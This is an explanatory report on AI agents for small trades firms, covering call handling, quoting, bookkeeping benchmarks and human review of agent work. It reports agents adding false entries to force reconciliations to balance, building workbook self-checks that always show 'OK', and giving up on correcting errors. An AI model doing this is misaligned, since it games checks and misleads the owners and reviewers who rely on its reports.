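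Handoff has an interest in this ranking, and it chose the drawings and supervised the answer key. The 25% tolerance is also generous. If every quantity behind a $2,000 estimate were 20% too low, the job would cost $2,500, and the profit on a $2,857 quote would fall from $857 to $357. The test leaves out labour, small fittings and prices, which make up much of a plumber's quote. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of complete, priced quotes for repair work, which rarely starts from a blueprint.

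Chicelli and colleagues also tried Bluebeam Max, an assistant for reading construction documents. It counted some doors twice when they appeared on more than one sheet, but when asked for a full takeoff, it either declined or requested the dimensions it lacked. An owner should want the same from a quoting agent, since it is better to spend a minute answering a question than to risk the job's profit on a guessed length of pipe.

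### Calls that should go straight to a person

Emergencies should go to a person because a delay or a wrong answer can injure someone. A caller who smells gas needs to leave the building and ring the gas emergency line, and a caller with water coming through a light fitting needs help at once. Wakeman passes urgent calls to the on-call phone along with steps that the business has written in advance. The agent may miss an emergency if the caller mentions only a funny smell near the boiler, so the owner should list symptoms as well as faults and have the agent transfer the call when in doubt. A three-person firm also needs a rota or an arrangement with another plumber so that someone answers the on-call phone.

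Complaints also need a person because someone has to judge whether the work was bad and whether to return to the job, refund the customer or refuse. An agent that apologises too readily may admit fault when the firm did nothing wrong. Anger alone doesn't seem to make voice agents fail. In the utility test by Meyer and colleagues, the systems completed 30.4% of calls with angry callers and 27.8% with calm ones, though the tasks differed.

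The third kind of call to pass on is a request for a price on work nobody has seen. An agent can safely give a fixed call-out charge from the price book, but any total it offers is a guess, because it cannot know, for example, that the heater is behind a built-in cupboard. The caller may treat that guess as a promise, whether or not it legally binds the firm. The agent should instead offer a visit or a call back from the owner.

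A caller who simply asks for a person should also reach one. Contractor's *How Have Customer Expectations Changed* (2026) reports a survey of 6,000 consumers in which 83% had asked for a person instead of an AI agent, and 69% had done so more than once.

### Results in real firms

There seem to be no independent trials of call-answering, scheduling or quoting agents in trades firms. Sellers supply most of the figures, and they disagree on how many calls firms miss. Wakeman cites industry data that 48% of calls to home-service businesses don't reach a person, while AutoRev puts missed calls at roughly a quarter.

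The most detailed claim is in Contractor's *Why Service Businesses Are Losing $5,000/Month to Manual Back-Office Work*, by the chief executive of FACITI, which installs AI receptionists. He reports that an unnamed heating and cooling firm with four technicians increased the share of calls it answered from 61% to 94% over 90 days. Its booked jobs rose 31% on about the same number of calls. There was no comparison group, and the season or the owner's extra time for chasing estimates may explain some of the rise in jobs.

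Even at face value, the figures suggest that an extra answered call is worth less than an ordinary one, because the firm answered 54% more calls but booked only 31% more jobs. If the calls it already answered kept producing jobs at the old rate, each extra call produced a little over half as many jobs as an ordinary one. The same article's estimate of $260 in lost revenue per missed call is based on a $400 job and a 65% chance of winning it. Adjusting for the lower booking rate reduces that to about $150, or $45 in profit at a 30% margin. Four such calls a month would still cover Wakeman's cheapest plan, so for most firms the subscription is a small risk compared with a wrong address or a careless promise.

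Callers may also refuse to talk to an agent. In the consumer survey, 85% preferred a person when contacting a local service, and a third would hang up on an AI. The survey comes from an advocate of live answering services, and people may act differently when their heater is leaking. According to the same article, 62% of callers won't leave a voicemail. By these figures, about 67 callers in 100 would stay on the line with an agent, while 38 would leave a message. An agent would therefore do worse than a receptionist but better than voicemail, which is all the plumbing firm has at four in the afternoon.

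News reports name some users but contain no measured results. The head of Art of Comfort told CBS News that the firm can now work without missing a call, and that AI cannot fix a broken business. The president of Oak Creek told Mena that ChatGPT had been worth the investment. Kiplinger's *Blue Collar Workers Add AI to Their Toolboxes* reports that tradespeople who use AI save an average of four hours a week, but the figure comes from a Housecall Pro survey.

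The nearest randomised evidence comes from online selling. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports that an AI sales agent raised revenue per visitor by 10% across 85 websites, compared with having no agent. A plumber's agent can only book a visit, whereas a website can complete the sale during the conversation. The plumbing firm earns nothing until someone turns up, finds the fault and quotes a price that covers the work.

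## How accurately can agents keep books and edit spreadsheets?

In tests published in 2026, the best general-purpose AI models put about four in five payments in the right account, but completed only about one in ten difficult month-end tasks without a mistake. The AI agents worked alone in these tests, and accountants who use AI and check its output may do better.

### Coding, reconciling and editing

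An agent coding one of the shop's 400 monthly transactions starts with a line on the bank statement, which gives a payee, a date and an amount. It looks up how the bookkeepers coded earlier payments to that payee, finds a receipt if there is one, and reads the chart of accounts, the list of every account the shop uses. The model then picks an account, often with a confidence score, a numerical estimate of how likely its choice is to be correct. Ordinary software checks that the account exists and saves or posts the entry.

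Digits, which sells accounting software, found that general-purpose models overlook which card or account a payment came from (*The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*, Public Accountant, 2025). A taxi fare on a director's card is probably travel, while one from the account that pays for deliveries may be a cost of sales. Digits also reduced miscoding by preventing models from suggesting ledger accounts that the client didn't have.

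Agents can also repeat old mistakes. If somebody coded the window cleaner's bill as advertising in January, the agent finds that entry in February and may well copy it, perhaps with a high confidence score. Such errors matter most in products that automatically post entries above a certain score.

To reconcile the shop's bank account, the agent starts from last month's closing balance and matches each ledger entry to a line on the statement. A single payout from the card processor may cover 60 sales, so some statement lines match many entries. The agent then has to explain whatever is left unmatched. If the shop recorded a deposit on the 31st and the bank recorded it on the 2nd, the difference is only timing, and the agent should list it and leave the ledger unchanged. In Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, an engineer at the software vendor DualEntry says that models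 fail badly at reconciliation when they skip this timing adjustment or make up intermediate steps. An agent told to bring the difference to zero may also add a false entry to make the two sides agree.

Editing a workbook is risky because the formulas are mostly out of sight. The agent reads the cells and formulas, often through a short program that it writes, then changes some of them and recalculates. If the shop's sales sheet adds up rows 2 to 31 and the agent enters a 31st day in row 32, the total leaves out that day's takings unless the agent also extends the formula. The agent may also replace a formula with its current result, which will be wrong once somebody changes a price. Few people would find either mistake by reading through the file. *Finch*, a benchmark drawn from the files of Enron and other financial institutions, contains 1,710 spreadsheets with 27 million cells, an average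 of nearly 16,000 per spreadsheet.

### Whole tasks from a month-end close

The test closest to a small practice's monthly work comes from Mercor, which builds tests and training data for AI models, and Ramp, a company with its own accounting agent. For Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, 42 accounting experts with a median of 11 years' experience worked on ten invented companies. Each company is frozen at a month-end, with a ledger, spreadsheets and PDFs. The experts wrote 160 tasks:

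- 61 reconciliations
- 45 tasks on schedules and accruals, such as working out costs that belong to the month but that nobody has billed yet
- 28 comparisons of actual figures with a budget or an earlier period
- 26 data-entry tasks, such as posting bills and journal entries

A typical task requires seven or eight files, which the agent has to find itself. The experts also wrote an average of 13.7 pass-or-fail criteria for each task. A language model marked the work and agreed with the majority of three experts on 97.1% of the criteria in a sample.

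Nine models attempted every task eight times. The table gives the top four and the last.

| Model | Criteria met | Tasks fully right on one attempt | Right at least once in eight (Pass@8) | Right all eight times (Pass^8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
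| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.4% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Pass@8 measures whether a model succeeds at least once in eight attempts, and Pass^8 measures whether it succeeds in all eight. If an agent has an 80% chance of getting a task right and its attempts are independent, it will almost certainly succeed at least once (1 − 0.2⁸, or over 99.99%), but it will succeed all eight times only 17% of the time (0.8⁸). Pass^8 matters more to a bookkeeper, who closes the books once and would have to do the work by hand to know which of eight versions was best.

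Failures also seem to depend more on the task than on luck. If Claude Fable 5 had the same 9.5% chance on every task, it would solve about 55% of them at least once in eight attempts and almost none in all eight. It actually solved 20.1% at least once and 1.9% every time, so it must get a few tasks right quite often and never solve most of the others. On 93 of the 160 tasks (58%), no model fully succeeded in any attempt. Running the agent a second time and comparing the answers would therefore miss many of its mistakes.

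Schedules and accruals were the hardest category for nearly every model. Claude Fable 5 met 51.0% of the criteria there, compared with 59.4% for reconciliations.

A model that costs much more to run can be only slightly more accurate. In a separate experiment, Benchek and colleagues capped the cost of each attempt. With a $1 cap, Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria and Muse Spark 1.1 met 47.2%. With a $50 cap, Claude Fable 5 met 55.2% at an average cost of $32.36, and Muse Spark 1.1 came within four percentage points of that at an average cost of $5.25. At those averages, ten such tasks a month would cost a practice about $324 with Claude Fable 5 and $53 with Muse Spark 1.1.

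The software around the model also made little difference. A version that copied the structure of Ramp's own system raised scores by an average of 1.2 percentage points. It left out the specialised accounting skills Ramp has developed for agents, so those may still help.

### $23,500 in the wrong account

One published sample task involves an invented Philadelphia law firm. When the firm pays a cost for a client and can recover it later, the payment belongs in an account for client cost advances. That account is an asset because somebody owes the firm the money. The task was to compare the firm's list of advances with the ledger and find any misplaced costs.

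Muse Spark 1.1 took 19 turns and made 41 tool requests. It found that the list and the ledger both showed $0.00, concluded that they agreed, and corrected the labels on three small entries worth $2,950. It missed $23,500 in fees to outside lawyers on one case. The firm had recorded these fees as an ordinary expense, which was partly why the advances account was empty, so the zero balance should have raised suspicion.

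The agent found the lawyers' bills but never opened the addendum that allowed the firm to recover the cost. Its final answer met 11 of the 24 criteria and advised that the ledger needed no adjustment. But the fees were in the wrong account, which overstated the firm's costs by $23,500, and the firm might have forgotten to claim the money back.

### Limits of the test

These 160 tasks are harder than an ordinary month's work, so the 56.4% score understates how well an agent would do on that work. The experts first wrote 599 tasks, on which leading models scored consistently high. Mercor then kept only the ten companies whose tasks were hardest for three earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This selection makes it easier to rank strong models.

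The agents could not ask questions, and Mercor removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or to ask for missing information. The test therefore doesn't measure whether an agent would ask or guess. A human bookkeeper would phone the shopkeeper about the $240 payment to the builders' merchant, and an agent that did the same might avoid some of these errors. The test also leaves out tax, audits and businesses with several currencies.

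Mercor has since changed the task set, and *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* now lists 100 tasks with 1,475 criteria and a top score of 71.5%. Newer models have probably improved, but the new tasks and a slightly different average make it impossible to say by how much. Mercor says the best models still complete only a small share of the tasks fully on the first attempt. The company also licenses training data from the same network of experts, so it benefits when tests show gaps that the data could fill.

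### Newer models on spreadsheets and audit files

Two later benchmarks include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) used their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, to test more than 20 agents on building 101 financial workbooks from a sheet of inputs and instructions. They estimate that the hardest task would take an experienced person 33 hours. An agent passed a task only if every answer was correct and the workbook met nearly all of the other quality criteria, such as keeping typed-in numbers out of formulas.

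The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. The true rate may be lower, because the language model that graded most criteria missed 11% of the faults that experts found. When only the answers counted, the best agent got 59% of medium and harder tasks right and 45% of the hardest. The top agents solved most of the easy tasks, which need no deep knowledge of finance. A plumber's job-cost sheet is probably closer to these than to a ten-year company forecast. The benchmark did not test small edits to an existing file, which most small firms need more often than a new financial model.

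*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on audit work, in which an accountant checks whether evidence supports a company's reported figures. The benchmark, supported by the company Modus Audit, has six invented companies with an average of 179 files each. Agents had to complete 45 workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record what they checked and concluded.

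| Model and reasoning effort | Criteria met | Workpapers that passed every check | Passed all eight times | Cost per workpaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 95.8% | 69.2% | 44.4% | $3.30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, medium | 94.8% | 65.8% | 31.1% | $6.49 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 91.0% | 43.6% | 13% | $2.96 |

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning text a model generates before it answers. Using the highest setting raised GPT-6 Astra's pass rate on workpapers from 43.6% to 71.1%, at a cost of $8.27 each, and increased the time taken from 8 minutes to 25. The setting mattered as much as the choice between these models, and a small firm may have no way to tell which setting its accounting product uses.

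Pass rates also varied widely by type of work. Averaged over all eleven models, 94.5% of workpapers passed when they tested whether the list of journal entries was complete, but only 4.2% passed when they covered money owed by customers. Grading covered about ten selected checks per workpaper, so one that passed could still have errors elsewhere.

Huang and colleagues also asked agents to review and correct finished workpapers, 28.9% of which would have passed unchanged. After a review by Claude Opus 5.5, 62.2% passed. After a review by GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, only 33.3% passed, and some workpapers got worse. A second agent can be a useful check, but even the best one left mistakes in more than a third of the workpapers.

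### Kinds of error

On MBABench-2.0, agents mostly got wrong answers because they misread the instructions (44% of failures) or lacked professional judgement (28%). Another 15% were technical failures, such as blank answer cells or formulas that showed errors once recalculated. Mistakes in building the spreadsheet model accounted for 11%, and missing sense checks for 2%. Among agents running on Claude or GPT models, misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of the failures.

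The month-end tasks produced a similar pattern. Benchek and colleagues examined 74 failures by the top three models and found no tool-use errors. Reasoning errors accounted for 59% to 79% of each model's failures. Stronger models have largely stopped making obvious mistakes, such as leaving a column empty, and most of their remaining errors are in work that looks finished.

| Kind of error | What an agent did | Found by | What would reveal it |
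|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the request | Paid a full monthly salary twice a month | Poeltl and colleagues | The employment terms |
| Compared unlike figures | Set a gross profit that included other income against a budget that left it out | Poeltl and colleagues | The definitions in the budget |
| Accepted the wrong authority | Released $15,000 of restricted money on a manager's report instead of the donor's written permission | Benchek and colleagues | The donor's letter |
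| Relied on weak evidence | Checked customers' payments against the client's own list | Huang and colleagues | The bank statement |
| Stopped searching too soon | Reported details as missing because the first schedule lacked them | Huang and colleagues | The full shipping log |
| Filled a gap | Used this year's transactions where the check required next year's | Huang and colleagues | The dates on the entries |
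| Lost a correct result | Worked out the right split of a cost, then changed the weights | Benchek and colleagues | The agent's earlier working |
| Built the sheet wrongly | Entered 45 loan payments instead of 46 | Poeltl and colleagues | The loan agreement |

A reviewer has to open the original document to catch most of these errors, because rechecking the arithmetic won't reveal them. The owner of a small firm often has an advantage over an outside accountant because she knows, for example, that she pays her staff every two weeks.

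Checks that an agent builds into its own workbook are a weak safeguard. Poeltl and colleagues describe a file by Grok 4.6 with a summary cell that showed "OK" unless another check contained the word "FAIL". When a check broke and showed an error message instead, the summary still showed "OK". In another workbook, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years and then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, which is true of any average.

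### Why vendors' tests give higher scores

DualEntry, which sells accounting software with built-in AI, tests models on 101 short tasks in eight categories, from coding to the month-end close. In March, GPT-5.4 had the top score, 77.3% (Chun, *AI Accounting Benchmark*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 later scored 79.2% (DualEntry, *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark*, 2026). By August, Grok 4.5 led 42 models with 84.2% (Abaza, *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting*, 2026).

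These scores are higher probably because the model is given everything it needs to answer, as in a sample question where a marketing company pays $450 to Staples and the model has to name the account, which is office supplies. By contrast, the law firm's task began with 90 files and a request in which none of them was named.

Scores on DualEntry's test also differ by task. A DualEntry engineer told Accounting Today that a model can score 92% on coding transactions and 30% to 40% on creating journal entries, which need several lines with exact amounts. The test has only 13 questions on coding transactions, so 92% is probably 12 right out of 13.

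DualEntry's results also call for caution because its score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 38.6% in March to 80.2% in August. Chance could not plausibly explain so large a gap on 101 questions, so DualEntry must have changed either the test or the way it ran the model. DualEntry also designed and ran the benchmark and sells a product that the results help to promote, although it called the benchmark independent in its March announcement.

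Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* makes the boldest claim. It compares general-purpose models, outsourced accountants and Digits' own product at coding the same 2,000 transactions from four businesses. An independent panel of accountants set the correct answers. The best general-purpose model scored 81%, or 87% with extra tools and context. Five of these models beat the accountants, and Digits' product scored 97.8%. Public Accountant reports that none of the 19 general-purpose models in an earlier Digits test reached 70%, on 17,792 transactions from more than 100 small businesses. The models have probably improved since then, although the two tests used different transactions.

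Digits tested only transaction coding, the narrowest job in any of these tests. A month-end task requires many such decisions. Suppose a task needs 14 correct decisions, about the average number of criteria in Mercor's tasks, and that mistakes are independent. An agent that gets each decision right 81% of the time would complete about 5% of tasks (0.81¹⁴). At 97.8% per decision, it would complete about 73% (0.978¹⁴). Models could therefore beat accountants at coding transactions and still be unable to close the books.

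| Test | Work | What counts as right | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (vendor) | Code one transaction | The correct account | 97.8% for its own product, 81% for a general-purpose model |
| Abaza, for DualEntry (vendor) | Answer one short accounting task | The correct answer | 84.2% |
| Huang and colleagues | Complete an audit workpaper | All of about ten checks | 71.1%, with GPT-6 Astra at the highest effort |
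| Poeltl and colleagues | Build a financial workbook | Every answer correct and nearly all quality criteria met | 16% |
| Benchek and colleagues | Complete a difficult month-end task | All of about 14 criteria | 9.5% on one attempt |

### How accurate are people?

Accounting experts did far better than any model in a quality check on Mercor's tasks, which offers the clearest comparison between agents and people. The experts, who had never seen the tasks, solved 20 of them from scratch with the same request and files that the agents received. Their answers matched the official ones on 273 of 276 criteria (98.9%) and in full on 19 of the 20 tasks. An agent that makes mistakes may still be better than the person who would otherwise do the work if that person is less accurate than these experts.

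That figure probably overstates the accuracy of everyday bookkeeping. Benchek and colleagues ran the check to find faulty tasks, and its participants were specialists rather than sole bookkeepers handling many clients under deadline. Digits' outsourced accountants may be closer to what a small firm can afford. The best of the general-purpose models that beat them scored 81%, so the accountants presumably scored lower. The two groups did different work, but the gap between them shows how much human accuracy depends on who does the job and what they know about the business.

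Experts also sometimes disagree about what is right. When three experts marked the same agents' answers for Mercor, they were unanimous on 89.2% of the criteria. Some differences in how a bookkeeper and an agent categorize transactions may also be matters of opinion, such as whether a $90 tool is equipment or a repair cost.

There is less evidence on how accurately people do spreadsheet and audit tasks. Poeltl and colleagues report no human pass rate for their workbooks, though they mention one costly mistake. In 2008, a junior employee's unclear spreadsheet led Barclays to buy 179 more assets from the failed bank Lehman Brothers than it intended. Huang and colleagues estimated that their workpapers would take an auditor 2 to 12 hours, compared with median agent times of 7 to 12 minutes, but too few auditors completed them to calculate a human accuracy rate.

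A small firm can get a more relevant baseline from its own records. If the accountant who prepared last year's tax return moved 60 of the firm's 4,800 transactions to a different account, then by that accountant's judgement the bookkeeper coded at most 98.75% of the transactions correctly. An agent that codes fewer of the same transactions correctly would add to the accountant's work.

### From an error rate to a year's books

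At 98% coding accuracy, a business with 400 transactions a month would have about 8 coding errors a month, or 96 a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of a month with none is about 1 in 3,200 (0.98⁴⁰⁰).

| Coding accuracy | Errors a month | Errors a year |
|---|---|---|
| 81% (best general-purpose model in Digits' test) | 76 | 912 |
| 87% (the same with extra tools and context) | 52 | 624 |
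| 97.8% (Digits' claim for its own product) | 9 | 106 |
| 98% | 8 | 96 |
| 99.75% | 1 | 12 |

The same number of errors can do very different amounts of damage. Recording eight parking receipts as "travel" instead of "vehicle costs" hardly matters, but recording the purchase of a van as a repair could change the year's profit by thousands of dollars. Errors also tend to cluster. If all eight receipts come from the same supplier, the bookkeeper can correct them together in a minute, but the agent will probably repeat the error every month until she does.

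How long an error lasts depends on the kind of account. Income and expense accounts reset to zero each year, so a repair coded as advertising distorts only one year's report. Balances such as cash, equipment and money owed to suppliers carry over from one period to the next, so an error in them stays until somebody corrects it.

Suppose the shop owes its suppliers $3,000 at the start of January. The bookkeeping practice moves the shop to new software, and an agent copies over the list of unpaid bills. The list includes a $900 bill that the shop paid in December, so the ledger starts at $3,900. The agent makes no mistakes after that.

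| Month | New bills | Payments | Correct closing balance | Closing balance in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $5,000 | $4,500 | $3,500 | $4,400 |
| February | $4,200 | $4,700 | $3,000 | $3,900 |
| March | $5,300 | $4,800 | $3,500 | $4,400 |

Although every entry in the table is correct, every closing balance is $900 too high. The bank account still reconciles because its opening balance was right and all later payments are in the ledger. If the agent then treats the old bill as overdue and schedules a payment, the shop will pay it twice.

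In practice, agents' bookkeeping errors accumulate. Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers in New York, showed this in 2025 with AccountingBench, which used a year of records from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Public Accountant reports that after the first month's close, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a certified accountant's. Errors compounded over the following months until balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models had sometimes recorded transactions before fully interpreting the source data, had trouble correcting them, and eventually stopped trying to correct the books.

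Newer models would probably stay accurate for longer than those of 2025, but they still build each period's figures on the last. In one MBABench-2.0 task, a ten-year daily forecast, leaving a single $100 expense out of the cash figures makes the cash balance wrong on every later day. The shop could stop such an error most easily before the January close, when a supplier statement would show that the $900 bill was no longer outstanding.

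## What do firms gain from agents, and do people catch the mistakes?

Accountants who use AI support more clients and close the books sooner than those who don't, but it is unclear how much of the difference AI causes. People who review AI's work miss many of its mistakes, and they seem to look less closely once approval becomes routine. Most of the evidence on gains covers AI tools in general, because few studies separate agents from other tools.

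### Accountants who use AI

The most detailed evidence on accountants comes from *Human + AI in Accounting* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Accounting Research* by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. They worked with a San Francisco company that builds and licenses accounting software, according to Resourceful Finance Pro's *AI in Accounting*. Nearly all the surveyed accountants used that company's software, so the results may not hold for practices that use other products.

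| Measure | AI users compared with non-users |
|---|---|
| Clients supported in a week | 55% more |
| Share of working time spent on data entry | 8.5 percentage points lower, for extensive users |
| Number of different accounts used in the ledger | 12% higher |
| Time to close the month's books | 7.5 days shorter |

These figures come from the 2025 working paper, which the blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) quotes at length. The figures in the journal version may differ. The surveys took place in November 2024 and March 2025, before the current generation of agents.

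The saving on data entry is about three and a half hours in a 40-hour week. Some accounts of the study give it as "8.5% less time" on routine work, which would be only 1.7 hours for an accountant who spends 20 hours a week on data entry.

Accountants who use AI support 55% more clients, but the three and a half hours they save on data entry can explain only a small part of that difference. Suppose an accountant without AI supports 20 clients in 40 hours, or two hours each. Saving three and a half hours would make time for fewer than two more clients, but 55% more would be 31 clients. AI users also log more billable hours, and they may work faster on other tasks. Some of them probably had more clients before they adopted AI, and adopted it because they were busy.

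The ledger measure counts how many different accounts a firm uses. If a shop's bookkeeper splits "payroll" into wages, bonuses and benefits, the owner learns more from the report. But an agent that scattered similar receipts across several accounts would also raise the count, so the 12% is evidence of more detail, not fewer errors.

Closing the books took an average of 21.6 days after the end of the month, and a reduction of 7.5 days brings that to about two weeks. A shopkeeper who lost money in January would find out in the middle of February instead of a week later.

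Experienced accountants used AI somewhat more for coding transactions and somewhat less for accruals, which were among the tasks agents did worst on in Mercor's test.

### Did AI cause the gains?

The firms in the study chose whether to use AI, and that choice may explain much of the difference. For example, one practice might receive its clients' receipts through an app within a day, while another with the same number of clients gets them in a carrier bag at the end of the quarter. The first would find it easier to connect an AI tool, but it would also close its books sooner without one, so comparing the two would wrongly attribute the app's effect to AI.

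Random assignment would solve this problem, because chance would decide who gets the tool. Choi and Xie planned a randomised controlled trial in the project's first registration, *Generative AI in Financial Reporting* (2024). The plan mentions about 300 accountants, of whom 100 were to take part in the comparison, 50 with AI and 50 without, and the other 200 were to answer surveys. At its last update, in April 2025, the registry entry listed no results. The later version, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), relies mainly on records from the software company and adds an experiment to deal partly with self-selection.

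The working paper includes a pilot of the experiment, in which Choi and Xie randomly assigned some participants to work with AI. Those participants chose the right account more often and finished sooner than those without it. This is better evidence of AI's effect than the 55% figure, though the task is a small part of an accountant's week. The result is also consistent with the modest gain from an AI sales agent in *Selling in the Wild*.

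Surveys of owners have the same weakness as the comparison of accounting firms, and they also rely on the owners' own estimates. PYMNTS found that 68% of small firms that use AI frequently grew their revenue in 2025, compared with 43% of occasional users and 37% of firms that rarely or never use it. PYMNTS says this does not establish that AI causes growth. Growth may instead lead firms to use AI, as when a plumber buys a call-answering agent because she has more enquiries than she can answer.

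In the PYMNTS survey, 72% of owners who used AI said they finish tasks faster, the benefit they named most often. Fewer, 44%, called the financial effect mostly or completely positive, while 22% saw as much harm as benefit, 7.5% called it mostly or completely negative, and 27% had noticed no effect so far. Frequent users estimated that AI saved them the equivalent of 16% of revenue in outside help, but those estimates are midpoints of ranges the owners picked, not figures from their accounts.

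In the same survey, about 22% of AI users reported extra work because of AI errors, and a similar share had paid somebody to fix or redo AI's work. These figures include only the errors that owners noticed. An owner could report a saving without ever discovering that her agent has been underpricing jobs by using a markup instead of a margin.

### What reviewers do with a confidence score

A confidence score helps a reviewer most if errors cluster among the low scores. Suppose an agent codes the shop's 400 monthly transactions and gets 8 wrong, with 5 of the errors among the 40 transactions it scored low and 3 among the 360 it scored high. A bookkeeper who checks only the 40 can catch 5 of the 8 errors while reviewing a tenth of the transactions. She would find one error per 8 items on average, compared with one per 50 if she checked them all. The scores help only if she examines the 40 more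 closely than the rest.

*AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that senior accountants in Choi and Xie's study stepped in when the software's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to take its answers at face value, even when it had flagged them as uncertain. Less experienced staff may also use the software's suggestions too little, according to a passage of the study that CFO Dive quotes.

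Experience may reduce the problem but not remove it. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants in general tended to follow the software's suggestions on uncertain transactions. Worry about mistakes evidently did not prevent this, since 62% of the accountants surveyed were concerned about errors in AI's work.

MIT Sloan suggests that senior accountants may be better at interpreting the scores. They may also know the right answer more often, in which case a low score only makes them stop and think. The difference matters in a small firm. The owner of the plumbing business has no training in accounts, but she knows that the tiles were for her own bathroom, so she can correct some low-scoring items that a trained stranger could not. She knows as little as a junior accountant about others, such as whether a new pump is a repair or equipment.

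A score of 95% also doesn't necessarily mean a 95% chance of being right. Some scores come from the likelihood that a language model assigns to its own words, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that this is not the probability that an accounting conclusion is correct. For example, if most payments to a builders' merchant are for repairs, a model may assign a very high likelihood to "repairs" as the next word, but that likelihood doesn't account for what the shopkeeper did with the tiles.

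A bookkeeper can test whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match the share of answers that are right. She takes a month of transactions a person has fully checked, groups them by score, and counts the errors in each group. In the example above, 357 of the 360 high-scoring transactions were right, or about 99%. If the software had scored them all at 99%, its scores would be accurate for that group, but a bookkeeper who trusted them would still miss 3 errors. She should repeat the count for each client, because a score that is accurate for a shop may be too high for a builder.

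Scores are more useful when the software gives a separate one for each detail. The audit system in *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) keeps a score for every field it reads from a document, and auditors can set thresholds by risk. On a supplier's bill, a bookkeeper could then see a high score for the name and a low one for the amount.

### Why approval becomes a habit

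Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead a person to follow a wrong suggestion, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues in which participants with an automated aid relied on it instead of checking the instruments themselves. They missed 41% of the problems the aid failed to report, while participants without an aid missed 3%.

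Nobody knows how often this happens with AI at work. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that three language models classified the 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents and agreed that 147 of them, or 11%, involved over-reliance. The database holds only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so a miscoded receipt would probably not be included.

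Bookkeepers naturally get into the habit of approving a reliable agent's work without reading it. If the agent codes 98% of the shop's 400 transactions correctly, a bookkeeper who approves them all unread is right 392 times. Checking each one properly for 30 seconds takes three hours and twenty minutes and uncovers at most 8 errors, which is at least 25 minutes for each error found. Many of those errors will be trivial, and after a hundred correct entries she has good reason to speed up. But she can then easily miss a more serious error, such as a van purchase coded as a repair, because it looks like all the other entries.

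A more accurate agent makes the remaining errors harder to catch. At 99.75% accuracy, a month of 400 entries contains one error, and the bookkeeper would have to read every entry with full attention to be sure of finding it. People are bad at this kind of watching. In experiments Norman Mackworth ran between 1948 and 1950, observers watching a clock-like dial for rare signals became markedly worse at spotting them within half an hour.

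### Tests of people who approve AI's work

The most direct evidence on how people respond to agents' permission requests comes from programmers, who have used agents longer than bookkeepers have. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

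Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% of testers refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not damage anything they owned, and they were not told what the study was measuring. An owner would probably check more carefully before releasing her own money. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had already clicked through 50 requests may have been hasty from the start. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, so it has an interest in showing that people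 approve badly. Still, the failure rate is so high that these objections seem unlikely to explain all of it.

By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some time turned off permission requests or told the program not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests off. A firm that relies on an approval step for safety should check whether anyone has disabled it.

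*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, and found a slower change over months.

| | Reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews | Reviewers' latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

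The agents may have improved over the period, which would justify more approvals. Yu and colleagues cannot rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality. But the size of the submissions hardly changed, and approvals of human programmers' code in the same projects fell. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Habit therefore seems to explain at least part of the change, though 28% of reviewers became stricter.

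Experience can also change how people supervise agents. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approving each action more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. They seem to watch and step in instead of approving every step. This may be a better use of attention, although a count of interruptions doesn't show whether people stopped the agent at the right moments. This approach also requires someone to watch the agent, which a plumber can't do while working under a sink.

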